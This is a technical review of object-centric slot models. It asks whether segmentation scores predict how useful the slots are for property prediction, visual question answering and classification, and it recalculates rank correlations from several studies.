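The researchers calculated rank correlations but left them out because most were not statistically significant. They also left out the photographs, where only three slot models had worked well enough to include. STEVE was the main exception on every synthetic dataset, with a lower ARI but good answers. DINOSAURv2 did well despite low covering scores on all three datasets. SPACE usually reconstructed images best, but its accuracy was the lowest of the slot models on Multi-dSprites and CLEVRTex and the highest on CLEVR.

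Nearly all the models were accurate on two of these datasets, so there was little variation for a segmentation score to predict. All six slot models reached between 90% and 98% accuracy on Multi-dSprites, and all but MONet exceeded 92% on CLEVR. Accuracy varied widely only on CLEVRTex, from 54% to 94%, where all three segmentation scores also correlated at least weakly with accuracy. This fits the earlier results on property prediction and planning, in which segmentation scores mainly separated models that had found the objects from models that hadn't.

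STEVE also provides some evidence from within one architecture. Its segmentation and reconstruction scores began to worsen after roughly 20,000 to 40,000 training steps, but the slots worked well after 500,000 steps of training on the synthetic datasets. One training run had poor scores but answered questions about as well as the others. Nazirjonov and colleagues instead found that SlotContrast's masks and planning success improved together during training.

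The evidence from STEVE is limited in two ways. Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues didn't publish accuracies for the early copies of the model, so the slots may have been just as useful when the masks were at their best. They also discarded unstable training runs and kept those with the best reconstruction and segmentation. The remaining runs therefore vary less in mask quality than STEVE runs normally would, which makes any relation with accuracy harder to detect.

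On CLEVR, DINOSAURv2's slots preserved an object's shape better than its colour. Using the slots, the transformer named the shape correctly 96.8% of the time but the colour only 63.0% of the time. Using the dense DINOv2 features from which DINOSAURv2 makes its slots, it named the colour correctly 99.7% of the time. The shape and colour answers came from the same slots with the same masks, so mask quality alone can't explain the difference in accuracy. The researchers found that DINOSAURv2 was very sensitive to its training settings on CLEVR, so other settings might have preserved more of the colour.

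### Why two strong correlations need not imply a third

ARI barely correlates with question answering, even though Dittadi and colleagues found that ARI correlates strongly with property prediction, and Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues found that property prediction correlates with question answering.

The second correlation is strong for most but not all properties. The table gives the rank correlation between how accurately a small network predicts each property and the overall accuracy of the answers.

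| Property | CLEVR | CLEVRTex | Multi-dSprites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Size | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| Material | 0.80 | 0.95 | not applicable |
| Colour | 0.25 | not applicable | 0.60 |
| Horizontal position | 0.58 | 0.93 | 0.28 |
| Vertical position | 0.57 | 0.93 | 0.47 |

Training a network to predict properties takes about a hundredth of the time needed to train one to answer questions, so the researchers recommend property prediction as a quick way to choose a representation. On these figures, the test should cover several properties, because colour alone would have been a poor guide on CLEVR.

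Correlation is not transitive. If $r_{AB}$ is the correlation between measures $A$ and $B$, and $r_{BC}$ the correlation between $B$ and $C$, then the third correlation must satisfy

$$r_{AC} \ge r_{AB}\,r_{BC} - \sqrt{(1-r_{AB}^2)(1-r_{BC}^2)}$$

With two correlations of 0.8, the right-hand side is $0.64 - 0.36 = 0.28$. The same bound holds for Spearman's coefficient, which is an ordinary correlation calculated on ranks. The bound guarantees a positive third correlation only if the squares of the first two add up to more than 1, so two equal correlations must each exceed about 0.71. If ARI and colour prediction correlated at 0.8 on Multi-dSprites, the correlation between ARI and the answers could still be zero, given the 0.60 in the table.

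Five invented models come close to the limit for two correlations of 0.8:

| Model | Rank by segmentation | Rank by property prediction | Rank by question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 4 |

Segmentation and property prediction have a rank correlation of 0.8, as do property prediction and question answering. Segmentation and question answering have a rank correlation of only 0.3, which is indistinguishable from zero with five models.

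This can easily happen when the middle measure combines two qualities. Predicting properties from single slots requires slots that both separate the objects and describe them accurately, whereas ARI measures only separation. If the transformer can compensate for poor separation by reading all the slots together, its answers depend mainly on the descriptions. Property prediction would then correlate with both ARI and question answering, even if those two were barely correlated with each other.

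Strictly, the bound applies only if all three measures come from the same models, and here they don't. Dittadi and colleagues didn't use CLEVRTex, and they tested neither STEVE nor DINOSAURv2, the two slot models that did best on it. Only three slot models and two of the datasets with property labels appear in both studies. The range of representations also differs. Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues predicted properties from every kind of representation, from VAEs to DINOv2, and representations that differ so much in quality tend to produce high correlations. They could compare ARI with accuracy only for the slot models, which are much more alike.

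So the two studies don't contradict each other. The most informative missing number is the correlation between ARI and property prediction among the newer slot models. Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues measured both but did not report it. If STEVE's slots allow accurate property prediction despite their poor masks, then the first link, between ARI and property prediction, fails for newer models. If they don't, the transformer must be using information that a small network can't extract from single slots.

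### Slots as input to a language model

Training a separate network for every dataset takes a lot of computation, and a small transformer with a fixed list of answers can handle only simple questions. Singh and colleagues instead trained one language model per representation and tested it on many benchmarks without further training. They first froze the language model and trained a small network to convert slots into input vectors for it. They then trained both on example instructions about images, so that the language model learned to answer questions using the slots.

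The two language models were Phi-2 (3 billion parameters) and Qwen2 (7 billion). The slot models supplied seven vectors per image, compared with 196 for dense DINOv2 features. The table gives some results with Phi-2 for DINOv2 and two of the slot models. FT-DINOSAUR has the better masks of those two slot models.

| Benchmark | What the questions test | DINOv2 | DINOSAURv2 | FT-DINOSAUR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
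| POPE (%) | whether a named object is present | 82.1 | 81.8 | 81.5 |
| MME perception (out of 2,000) | existence, counting, colour, landmarks, written text | 1,284 | 1,123 | 1,016 |
| NaturalBench (%) | paired images and questions that defeat guessing | 8.4 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| CVQA, numerical (%) | how many objects there would be after a change | 37.0 | 34.5 | 39.1 |

FT-DINOSAUR did worse than DINOSAURv2 on nearly all the general benchmarks. Neither matched the dense features on tasks that need fine visual detail, and Dey and colleagues later found the same on perception-heavy questions with other language models. FT-DINOSAUR did best on the numerical CVQA questions, where even DINOv2 scored only nine points above the baseline that replaces the image with random noise. On CVQA's yes-or-no questions, that baseline scored 71.4%, higher than any representation, so those questions are useless for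 comparing slots.

The type of question mattered too. On GQA, FT-DINOSAUR was the most accurate slot model on questions about whether an object exists (80.0%, against 78.0% for DINOSAURv2). It trailed DINOSAURv2 by about two points on what kind of thing an object is, and by just over one point on relations between objects. Good separation may help most with deciding whether an object is present, though the two models were practically level on POPE, which also tests this.

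### One model changes the correlation

Singh and colleagues measured the relation directly by comparing four slot models on segmentation and question answering. StableLSD uses Slot Attention with a pretrained image generator as its decoder. Their own model, mFRESA, extends StableLSD by also reconstructing DINOv2 features and a map of edge directions. The segmentation scores are from COCO, and the question-answering accuracies are from VQA-v2 with the smaller language model.

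| Model | mIoU | Rank | Accuracy (%) | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-DINOSAUR | 34.52 | 1 | 60.97 | 4 |
| mFRESA | 30.60 | 2 | 65.75 | 1 |
| DINOSAURv2 | 27.25 | 3 | 63.84 | 2 |
| StableLSD | 24.52 | 4 | 62.06 | 3 |

The differences in rank are 3, 1, 1 and 1, so their squares sum to 12 and the rank correlation is $1 - 72/60 = -0.2$, which matches the published value. Singh and colleagues call this a negative correlation and take it as evidence that segmentation and usefulness are unrelated.

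Without FT-DINOSAUR, the other three models rank in the same order on both measures, and the correlation becomes +1. Leaving out any one of the other models instead makes it −0.5. These correlations don't change with mBO in place of mIoU, or with accuracy on NaturalBench or SugarCrepe in place of VQA-v2, because each substitute ranks the models in the same order as the measure it replaces. The substitutes therefore don't provide independent support for the result.

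Four models are too few for a meaningful correlation coefficient. Of the 24 possible orderings, 22 give a correlation at least as far from zero as −0.2. The +1 among the remaining three models is also weak evidence, since two rankings of three models would match by chance one time in six.

The table shows that a model can have the best masks of a group and still give the worst answers. FT-DINOSAUR's mIoU is more than seven points above DINOSAURv2's, but its accuracy is almost three points lower. Each accuracy figure comes from a single trained language model because training several would have taken too many resources. The researchers repeated only the evaluation, with slight randomness in the answers, and the scores barely changed. The scores might vary more if the language model were trained again, so a gap of one or two points between slot models could be due to chance.

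### The cost of adjusting the encoder

Singh and colleagues suggest that FT-DINOSAUR does poorly because it continues to train DINOv2 on COCO, while the other slot models keep DINOv2 frozen. COCO is small compared with the 142 million images on which DINOv2 originally trained. Adjusting the network to find objects in a small dataset could erase general visual knowledge that other questions require.

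If this explanation is right, FT-DINOSAUR is a poor test of whether better masks help. Fine-tuning would have improved its masks but damaged its features, and the damage could have hidden any benefit from the masks. This explanation fits the property-prediction results on photographs, where averages of the original DINOv2 features under FT-DINOSAUR's masks predicted an object's category much better than the model's slots did. But that comparison also replaced the slot vectors with plain averages, so it doesn't prove that fine-tuning caused the loss. A direct test would train two otherwise identical slot models, one with a frozen encoder and one with a fine-tuned encoder, and then use the same masks to collect features from each encoder.

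The mFRESA experiments offer a cleaner comparison because they change one architecture step by step and keep its encoder frozen throughout. They start with StableLSD, then add reconstruction of DINOv2 features, and then add reconstruction of edges. The mIoU is measured on a set of GQA photographs, and the other columns show accuracy in per cent.

| Version | mIoU | GQA | VQA-v2 | OOD-CV | SugarCrepe |
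|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StableLSD | 47.94 | 51.45 | 62.06 | 52.89 | 72.92 |
| with DINOv2 features | 55.76 | 52.21 | 61.40 | 54.20 | 75.92 |
| with DINOv2 features and edges | 56.92 | 53.90 | 65.58 | 55.27 | 77.27 |

Better masks came with better answers at every step except one, but the sizes of the improvements don't match. The first change raised mIoU by almost eight points but slightly lowered accuracy on VQA-v2. The second raised mIoU by about one point and accuracy on VQA-v2 by more than four. Both changes also gave the slots more to reconstruct, which probably made them store more information, and that could have improved the answers even without better masks.

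### Scoring the answer and the masks together

Accuracy alone doesn't show whether the language model used the right slot. The answer to a question about a dog's colour may come from the dog's slot or from a background slot into which information about the dog has leaked. Singh and colleagues use the term representation fragmentation for cases where information about an object is spread over several slots or sits in the wrong one. In localisation fragmentation, the masks fail to cover the object properly. Ordinary accuracy doesn't reveal either problem, and a segmentation score doesn't reveal representation fragmentation.

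Their proposed score, attribution-aware grounded accuracy (AwGA), gives credit for a correct answer only to the extent that the slots behind it cover the right objects. For each question, the researchers calculate how strongly a small change in each slot would affect the predicted answer. They take the $K$ most influential slots, combine their masks into one region $P_i$, and compare it with the true region $G_i$ of the objects that the question concerns. In simplified form,

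$$\text{AwGA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i \cdot \text{IoU}(P_i, G_i)$$

where $N$ is the number of questions and $c_i$ is 1 if answer $i$ is correct and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the dog covers ten patches. If the most influential slot covers eight of them and two patches of grass, the slot and the dog share 8 of the 12 patches they cover together, so a correct answer scores 0.67. If the most influential slot covers only the sky, a correct answer scores zero, even if another slot outlines the dog perfectly. Grounded accuracy, a simpler score, would still give credit in that case because it checks the predicted masks but not which slots influenced the answer.

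The test set contains 10,000 GQA questions. GQA supplies boxes around the relevant objects, and a segmentation network converted these into masks. The test set excludes images with more than seven boxes and those in which the boxes cover less than a tenth of the picture, so it favours large objects. The table shows results for eight slot models. DINOSAUR, SPOT and VQDINO reconstruct pretrained features, while StableLSD and SlotDiffusion reconstruct images with a generative model.

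| Model | mIoU | Accuracy, 3B | AwGA, 3B | Accuracy, 7B | AwGA, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-DINOSAUR | 59.09 | 61.05 | 13.25 | 65.21 | 15.36 |
| mFRESA | 56.92 | 67.58 | 13.91 | 71.41 | 15.88 |
| SlotDiffusion | 54.91 | 61.54 | 12.42 | 65.75 | 13.85 |
| SPOT | 53.76 | 64.08 | 12.81 | 68.32 | 15.14 |
| DINOSAUR | 50.52 | 60.13 | 11.64 | 64.05 | 13.47 |
| VQDINO | 48.50 | 65.55 | 12.13 | 68.18 | 13.47 |
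| DINOSAURv2 | 47.99 | 66.27 | 11.92 | 68.54 | 12.44 |
| StableLSD | 47.94 | 64.64 | 11.49 | 69.02 | 13.37 |

The paper's caption for this table gives the rank correlation between mIoU and accuracy as 0.35 with the smaller language model and 0.50 with the larger one, but the correlations calculated from the printed rows are negative. For the smaller model, the squared differences in rank add up to 106, which gives $1 - 636/504$, or about −0.26. For the larger model, they add up to 108, which gives about −0.29. Neither the paper's ICML 2026 conference page nor Singh and colleagues' project page gives corrected figures. The error could be in either the caption or the rows.

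Recalculating from the rows also shows how much depends on single models, and how AwGA relates to the two older measures.

| Rank correlation between | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| mIoU and accuracy, according to the caption | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| mIoU and accuracy, from the printed rows | −0.26 | −0.29 |
| the same, without FT-DINOSAUR | −0.04 | −0.07 |
| the same, without mFRESA | −0.68 | −0.71 |
| mIoU and AwGA | 0.88 | 0.92 |
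| accuracy and AwGA | 0.17 | −0.04 |

Without FT-DINOSAUR, the correlation is close to zero, so the perfect agreement among three models in the smaller comparison doesn't extend to this larger group. Without mFRESA, which does well on both measures, the correlation is strongly negative. The two language models don't provide separate confirmation, because both receive the same slots.

Eight models are still too few to show that the relation is negative or absent. With eight models, a rank correlation must exceed about 0.74 in absolute value to be significant at the 5% level. For a measured value of −0.26, a rough 95% interval runs from −0.8 to +0.55. So if the printed rows are right, a very strong positive relation is unlikely, but a moderate one is possible. If the caption is right, even a strong one is possible. Reliably detecting a true correlation of 0.5 would take about 30 models, and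 they would have to differ from one another more than several variants of DINOSAUR do.

AwGA ranks the models almost exactly as mIoU does, and its ranking is almost unrelated to accuracy. This is partly because the score multiplies correctness by mask overlap. The eight accuracies lie within about 12% of one another, while mIoU varies by more than 20%, so differences in the masks can affect the ranking more. FT-DINOSAUR comes second on AwGA with both language models, despite having the second-lowest accuracy. Anyone using AwGA to measure usefulness would therefore conclude that better masks make slots more useful, mostly because better masks raise the score.

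AwGA is better suited to checking how a model reaches its answers. Its scores are all low, from 11 to 16 out of 100, although the models answer 60% to 71% of the questions correctly. This implies that even for correct answers, the masks of the most influential slots have an average overlap of only about 0.2 with the relevant objects. Much of the information may be in the wrong slots, but the measure of influence could also be inaccurate. Calculating each slot's influence in a different way lowered the scores by roughly a third, although the models still ranked in a similar order (a correlation of 0.77 across six models). Removing or replacing the supposedly influential slots would show whether the answers depend on them.

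## Why masks and usefulness come apart

A segmentation score depends only on the masks, while a downstream model usually receives only the slots. Two hypothetical models show how far the quality of the masks can diverge from the usefulness of the slots. Both process pictures of a cube and a ball. Each object covers 100 pixels and has one of eight equally common colours.

The outline model separates the two objects perfectly, so its FG-ARI is 1. Its decoder only has to reconstruct a depth map, an image of how far away each point is, so its slots store position and outline but not colour. A red cube and a blue cube in the same place produce identical slots. No downstream model, however large, can recover the colour from these slots, and a guess is right one time in eight.

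The split model cuts the cube into equal halves and gives each half its own slot, which lowers FG-ARI to 0.75. But both slots record the whole cube's colour, shape, size and position, so a downstream model can answer questions about the cube from either one. It can even count correctly if it learns to treat two slots with the same shape and position as one object. Slots in real models can also hold information about pixels outside their masks, because each patch vector in a vision transformer such as DINOv2 already contains information from other parts of the image.

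FG-ARI ranks the outline model first, although the split model is better for any question about colour and no worse for questions about position. Real models have both faults to varying degrees. How much the faults matter depends on what the decoder has to reconstruct, what the encoder already represents, how many slots there are, how finely the annotators divided the scene, and how capable the downstream model is.

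### What the decoder has to rebuild

Training rewards a slot for storing something only if the decoder needs it. In models like DINOSAUR, which reconstruct the features of a pretrained network, the loss for one image is

$$\sum_i \Bigl\lVert t_i - \sum_k \alpha_{ik}\,\hat t_{ik}\Bigr\rVert^2$$

where $t_i$ is the true feature vector of patch $i$, $\hat t_{ik}$ is the decoder's prediction of it from slot $k$, and $\alpha_{ik}$ is that slot's share of the patch. The shares $\alpha$ are the masks, while the slots' contents affect the loss mainly through $\hat t$. A slot can therefore leave out anything that barely changes $t_i$, which may be why DINOSAURv2's slots often failed to convey colour on CLEVR.

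Dey and colleagues tested how much information slots lose by training a 7-billion-parameter language model to answer questions from features that a slot model's decoder had rebuilt. With features rebuilt from DINOSAURv2's slots, the language model scored 82.2% on POPE, a set of questions about whether an object is present, and 55.8% on CV-Bench, which tests counting, spatial relations, depth and distance. It scored almost the same with the slots themselves (82.6% and 56.5%) and higher with the original DINOv2 features (86.8% and 59.2%).

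The decoder has been trained to read these slots more than any other network has. If it can't recover the missing information, the slots probably don't contain it, as in the outline model. The test isn't conclusive, because a decoder trained to reduce average error may fail to reconstruct small details that the slots contain.

### What the encoder already represents

Slots can only summarise what the encoder supplies, and a better encoder can make them more useful without improving the masks. In *Object-Centric Learning for Part-Whole Hierarchies*, Karimi Mamaghan, Kapl and colleagues (2026) trained DINOSAUR with seven slots on several frozen encoders, then fine-tuned a language model to write captions or answer questions from the slots. When they replaced a small DINOv2 encoder with a large DINOv3 one, FG-ARI on COCO barely changed (39.9 to 39.8 out of 100). The caption score, CIDEr, which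 measures how closely captions match human-written ones, rose from 99.3 to 108.7. Accuracy on the GQA questions did not improve (47.5% to 47.1%), so the benefit depended on the task.

Slots can also inherit an encoder's weaknesses. *Object-Aware DINO (Oh-A-Dino)* (2025) tested how well representations retrieve images containing particular objects, and found that DINO features were inconsistent at matching colour. Slots were generally worse than DINO features at predicting object attributes. As a remedy, the paper adds vectors from a small VAE trained on segmented pieces of the image.

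Even annotated masks can't replace a strong encoder. *Mask-supervised Object-centric Representation Learning with LeJEPA* (2026) used them to train an object representation on COCO. A linear classifier using that representation identified single objects with a balanced accuracy (the average over classes) of 55.5%, compared with 50.3% for the best of the other models trained on COCO and 71.4% for DINOv2.

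FT-DINOSAUR produces good masks but answers questions less well than models with worse masks. In *Zero-Shot Object-Centric Representation Learning*, Didolkar, Zadaianchuk and colleagues (2024) designed it to train the encoder, on the premise that general-purpose features are not ideal for finding objects. Training the encoder in the original DINOSAUR led to a collapse, because the encoder also supplied the features to be predicted and could make them trivially easy to predict. Didolkar and colleagues therefore used a frozen copy of the encoder to supply these targets and trained only the working copy. They evaluated the model by its masks and left it to later work to test how useful the slots were.

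FT-DINOSAUR is trained to rebuild the features of a frozen copy of the original DINOv2, at least for COCO photographs. This training rewards keeping much of the general visual knowledge that Singh and colleagues suggest fine-tuning erased, so their explanation is less certain. FT-DINOSAUR's slots may also be weaker because they are smaller. In Dey and colleagues' comparison, each of its slots had 256 numbers, while each DINOSAURv2 slot had 768.

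### More slots, worse masks, similar answers

Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues also trained DINOSAUR with 35 slots instead of seven, with otherwise identical training. The table includes the encoder's ungrouped patch features for comparison. PACO is a second set of annotations covering objects and their parts. The caption and GQA results for the two DINOv3 encoders come from one training run each, and the other figures are averages over three runs.

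| Encoder and input | FG-ARI, COCO | mBO, COCO | mBO, PACO objects | Captions (CIDEr) | GQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 small, 7 slots | 39.9 | 28.0 | 18.2 | 99.3 | 47.5 |
| DINOv2 small, 35 slots | 20.3 | 22.9 | 23.1 | 99.2 | 48.1 |
| DINOv2 small, ungrouped | – | – | – | 104.1 | 49.3 |
| DINOv3 small, 7 slots | 36.7 | 28.9 | 18.5 | 96.2 | 45.9 |
| DINOv3 small, 35 slots | 19.9 | 24.3 | 23.9 | 93.4 | 47.7 |
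| DINOv3 small, ungrouped | – | – | – | 100.4 | 49.2 |
| DINOv3 large, 7 slots | 39.8 | 29.7 | 18.9 | 108.5 | 47.0 |
| DINOv3 large, 35 slots | 20.7 | 24.3 | 23.9 | 108.8 | 49.1 |
| DINOv3 large, ungrouped | – | – | – | 117.1 | 51.0 |

FG-ARI fell by almost half with every encoder, but GQA accuracy rose slightly, from 47.45% to 48.09% with DINOv2 and by about two points with each DINOv3 encoder. Caption quality barely changed, except with the small DINOv3 encoder, where it got worse. Someone who chose between the two versions by FG-ARI would pick the one that answers slightly less accurately.

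The experiment doesn't show that splitting objects is harmless, because more slots also carry more information, which could have compensated for any harm from the splitting. Seven slots of 256 numbers hold 1,792 numbers, and 35 hold 8,960. A cleaner test would keep the total fixed, for example with about 51 numbers in each of the 35 slots. The researchers passed every representation through an adapter that produces 64 vectors for the language model, but they point out that this doesn't equalise the information going into the adapter. The ungrouped DINOv2 features, which gave better captions and answers than any of the slot models, contain 98,304 numbers.

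Other results suggest the amount of data isn't the whole explanation either. Kapl and colleagues used a trainable layer to expand DINOSAURv2's seven slots into 256 vectors, as many as the dense features have. With the small downstream model, accuracy on unseen combinations at the easy level of CLEVRTex fell from 76.5% to 69.6%. Adding vectors therefore doesn't help if they contain no new information.

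Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues also built a "top-down" model that finds seven objects and then divides each into four parts. Its 28 part slots hold 3,584 numbers in total, fewer than half as many as the 35 ordinary slots hold. They still gave slightly better captions (100.2) and answers (48.6%), although the top-down model is more complex.

A "bottom-up" model did the reverse, forming 32 part slots and then grouping them into seven object slots. It had the best FG-ARI of the models built on DINOv2 (41.3), but its object slots gave slightly worse captions (98.7) and answers (47.2%) than ordinary DINOSAUR. These differences are close in size to the variation between training runs, so they show at most that the better masks didn't help. A likely reason is that the object slots receive the image only through the part slots, so they can't recover anything the part slots drop.

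### How finely annotators divided the scene

With 35 slots instead of seven, mean best overlap fell on COCO but rose on PACO. The PACO evaluation used 2,183 photographs from COCO's validation set, so the two evaluations differ mostly in which objects the annotators outlined. The low PACO scores with seven slots suggest that many PACO objects are small, and finer masks would fit small objects better. Most of the improvement on PACO was in rough matches. With DINOv2, the share of objects matched to a mask with an IoU of at least 0.25 doubled from 13% to 26%, but the share with an IoU of at least 0.5 rose only from 5.8% to 7.0%.

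There is no single correct way to divide a photograph into objects. Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues give the example of a chair, which could be one object or a back, a seat and legs. Reconstruction loss doesn't specify which division the model should learn. Suppose a picture shows two chairs of 100 pixels each, half back and half seat. A model with one mask per chair has an ARI of 1 if the annotators outlined whole chairs and 0.50 if they outlined backs and seats separately. A model with one mask per back and one per seat has the opposite scores, because ARI treats the two groupings symmetrically. Changing the annotations therefore reverses the ranking, even though neither model's slots have changed. Whole chairs are more convenient for counting chairs in a room, while separate parts are more convenient for a robot that has to grip a chair by its back.

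Researchers often give the model a hint about the right level of detail. Didolkar and colleagues tested slot models on eight datasets and set the number of slots for each one to match the expected number of objects per scene. They list this as a limitation to remove in future work. They also tested Segment Anything, a segmentation network trained on a large collection of labelled masks. A large version that could vary its number of masks had the best FG-ARI on seven of the eight datasets. A smaller version with a fixed number of masks did worse than the unsupervised slot models on many of the datasets. Its smaller size explains part of that drop, but Didolkar and colleagues also attribute the large version's success to its variable number of masks, which lets it capture small objects.

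The top-down model's part slots are a clear case of useful slots that don't match the annotations. Using them gave better answers than using any other slots built on DINOv2, yet only 2.2% of PACO's annotated parts matched one of their masks with an IoU of at least 0.5. The model divides each image into a grid of only 16 by 16 patches, so it could hardly have outlined a small part accurately.

### What the downstream model can do for itself

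A downstream model can compensate for bad grouping, as with the split model, but not for missing content, as with the outline model. Larger downstream models should therefore depend less on good masks. They may not need slots at all if the dense features already indicate which patches belong together.

Dey and colleagues tested this with a simple classifier that predicts whether two patches belong to the same object. Given patch vectors $x_i$ and $x_j$, it computes

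$$s = \sigma(x_i^\top W x_j + b)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1, and $W$ and $b$ are learned from labelled masks. For slot models, they counted two patches as belonging together if the same slot claimed both. The table shows percentage accuracy on COCO photographs.

| Source of the grouping | Large objects | Medium | Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense DINOv2 features | 71.1 | 79.6 | 79.2 |
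| FT-DINOSAUR | 75.4 | 76.9 | 69.8 |
| DINOSAUR | 68.3 | 76.7 | 74.7 |

The dense features did better except on large objects, where FT-DINOSAUR led. The comparison favours the dense features, since the classifier learned from labelled masks and the slot models had no labels, but it shows that the grouping is easy to extract from them. A transformer's attention layers also compare pairs of vectors through a learned matrix, so a transformer given patches can in principle learn to group them itself. This would explain why slots helped Kapl and colleagues' small downstream model much more than the larger one.

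The type of downstream model matters as well as its size. An agent that had to push a block did far better with SLATE's slots than with Slot Attention's, even though SLATE's masks were slightly worse. This advantage appeared only when a transformer combined the slots.

Irrelevant objects can reduce the accuracy of even large vision-language models. Dey and colleagues used an object detector to find whatever a question mentioned and blacked out the rest of the image. Accuracy on POPE rose from 80.5% to 81.7% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 78.7% to 81.9% for Qwen-2.5-VL. On CV-Bench, both gained about one point. The POPE result probably overstates the benefit of removing irrelevant objects. When a question mentions an object that isn't there, a good detector finds nothing and the whole image turns black, which makes "no" an easy answer.

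### Changing the masks under a fixed classifier

Most comparisons of slot models change the masks and the slot contents together. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by not using slots. Its method, OCCAM (Object-Centric Classification with Applied Masks), cuts out the part of the image under each mask, places it on a grey background and enlarges it. The pretrained network CLIP classifies each cut-out, and OCCAM uses the prediction for the mask that seems to show the main object. CLIP receives no further training, so researchers can change the source of the masks without changing the classifier.

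One study compared masks from FT-DINOSAUR, with five slots, and from HQES, a segmentation network trained on about 151,000 images with labelled masks. HQES is a much better segmenter. On MOVi-E, a dataset of crowded synthetic scenes, it scored 87.2 on FG-ARI and 63.8 on mBO, while FT-DINOSAUR scored 71.1 and 29.9.

The test images had misleading backgrounds. Waterbirds shows land and water birds pasted onto land or water, and its score is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group of images the classifier handles worst. ImageNet-9 puts objects on backgrounds taken from other classes, and ImageNet-D contains generated images of objects in odd places, such as plates in a swimming pool. The researchers selected the main object's mask in two ways. One uses the true label and picks the mask for which CLIP gives that label the highest probability. The other works without the label, using how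 certain a group of five CLIP models is about each cut-out. All scores are percentages.

| Masks | How the mask was selected | Waterbirds | ImageNet-9 | ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 83.6 | 91.9 | 17.6 |
| FT-DINOSAUR | with the true label | 92.1 | 93.8 | 57.7 |
| HQES | with the true label | 96.0 | 95.2 | 68.0 |
| FT-DINOSAUR | by certainty | 83.8 | 84.0 | 52.4 |
| HQES | by certainty | 86.8 | 88.6 | 60.4 |

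HQES masks gave higher accuracy than FT-DINOSAUR masks in all six comparisons. Better segmentation was more useful here because the masks determined which pixels CLIP received, and CLIP computed a new representation of each cut-out from those pixels. The result supports using good masks, but it doesn't show what FT-DINOSAUR's own slots contain.

Selecting a mask with the true label uses the very information the classifier is meant to predict. It also gives an advantage to methods that produce more masks, since each extra mask is another chance for CLIP to favour the right label by luck. This seems to matter little, at least on Waterbirds. Accuracy there was 96.7% with the true outlines of the birds and 96.0% with HQES masks selected using the label. In a sample of 100 images, the label-based method selected something other than the bird only five times.

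Without the label, most of the gain on Waterbirds disappears, and FT-DINOSAUR's masks improve accuracy by only 0.2 points. On ImageNet-9, accuracy is 7.9 points lower with FT-DINOSAUR's masks and 3.3 points lower with HQES's masks than with CLIP alone. Only ImageNet-D, where CLIP alone does very badly, keeps most of its gain. So even good masks can reduce accuracy if the system selects the wrong object.

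Masks also can't correct errors that have nothing to do with the background. CounterAnimals contains photographs of animals in common and uncommon surroundings, and CLIP is 15 points more accurate on the common ones. With HQES masks and label-based selection, the gap was still 8.5 points. Rubinstein and colleagues conclude that the animals in the uncommon surroundings are probably harder to recognise for reasons other than the background.

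### Changing masks and contents separately

Dey and colleagues provide the most direct test of how masks and slot contents each affect answers. They replaced the slots of two models with patch averages (the mean DINOv2 features under each mask) and trained the same kind of language model on each set of vectors. FT-DINOSAUR has better masks than DINOSAURv2, with an FG-ARI of 48.8 against 40.5 and an mBO of 36.3 against 27.7. The MME score combines perception and reasoning questions.

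| Masks | Contents | MME | POPE (%) | CV-Bench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOSAURv2, 7 | its own slots | 1,510 | 82.6 | 56.5 |
| DINOSAURv2, 7 | patch averages | 1,537 | 82.4 | 56.2 |
| FT-DINOSAUR, 7 | its own slots | 1,436 | 82.3 | 55.5 |
| FT-DINOSAUR, 7 | patch averages | 1,614 | 83.0 | 58.5 |
| FT-DINOSAUR, 144 | patch averages | 1,600 | 84.1 | 58.7 |

With patch averages as the contents, FT-DINOSAUR's masks raised scores on all three benchmarks, by 78 points on MME, 0.6 on POPE and 2.4 on CV-Bench. Keeping those masks but replacing FT-DINOSAUR's slots with patch averages raised scores even more, by 178 points on MME, 0.7 on POPE and 3.0 on CV-Bench. The better masks therefore helped, but the weaker slots more than cancelled the benefit, so comparing only the two complete models would suggest that better masks do harm.

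The comparison involves only two sources of masks, so some other difference between them could explain the result. The gain on POPE is also small enough to be chance. The same masks did not improve predictions of an object's category or position from patch averages. One possible reason is that a property predictor handles one object at a time, while CV-Bench includes questions about the number and relative positions of objects. Those questions are harder to answer if two objects share a mask.

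Increasing the number of masks from seven to 144 hardly changed the answers, even though the language model received about 20 times as many numbers. Splitting the objects doesn't seem to have made the answers much worse, but the extra detail didn't improve them much either.

### Clusters as a baseline

Clustering the encoder's features is a less compute-intensive alternative to training a slot model. When Seitzer and colleagues introduced DINOSAUR, they used k-means on DINO features as a baseline for masks. *A clustering baseline for object-centric representations* (Baldassarre, Somerville Roberts and colleagues, 2025) used the cluster centres as the representation. According to Kapl and colleagues, it evaluated them by classifying scenes and recognising actions in videos, and argued against judging object representations mainly by segmentation.

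The strength of this baseline depends on the number of clusters. In Kapl and colleagues' tests on unseen combinations, seven clusters did far worse than seven slots. With 128 clusters, however, the small downstream model scored within 1.4 points of its result with the full dense features on every dataset and level of difficulty. The larger downstream model fell up to 4.7 points short.

Those images contain at most six objects, so most of the 128 clusters must cover fragments of objects or background. FG-ARI would probably be very low, but the vectors are still useful because averaging has removed little information. Slot Attention's advantage in this test was that it lost less information with only seven vectors, which a mask score would not measure. Reporting a clustering baseline at several sizes alongside any new slot model would show how much of the model's usefulness comes from learning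 and how much from the encoder.

### Should the benchmarks change?

Rubinstein and colleagues argue that the field should stop treating segmentation as its main test, and that judging slots mainly by whether each isolates one object is too restrictive. Supervised segmenters far outperform slot models, even on kinds of images they weren't trained on. On MOVi-E, Segment Anything reached an mBO of 69.7, compared with 29.9 for FT-DINOSAUR. Rubinstein and colleagues therefore consider object separation largely solved, and think researchers should test the benefits that originally motivated object-centric learning, such as coping with unfamiliar images and learning from fewer examples. They found little evidence so far for several of these benefits.

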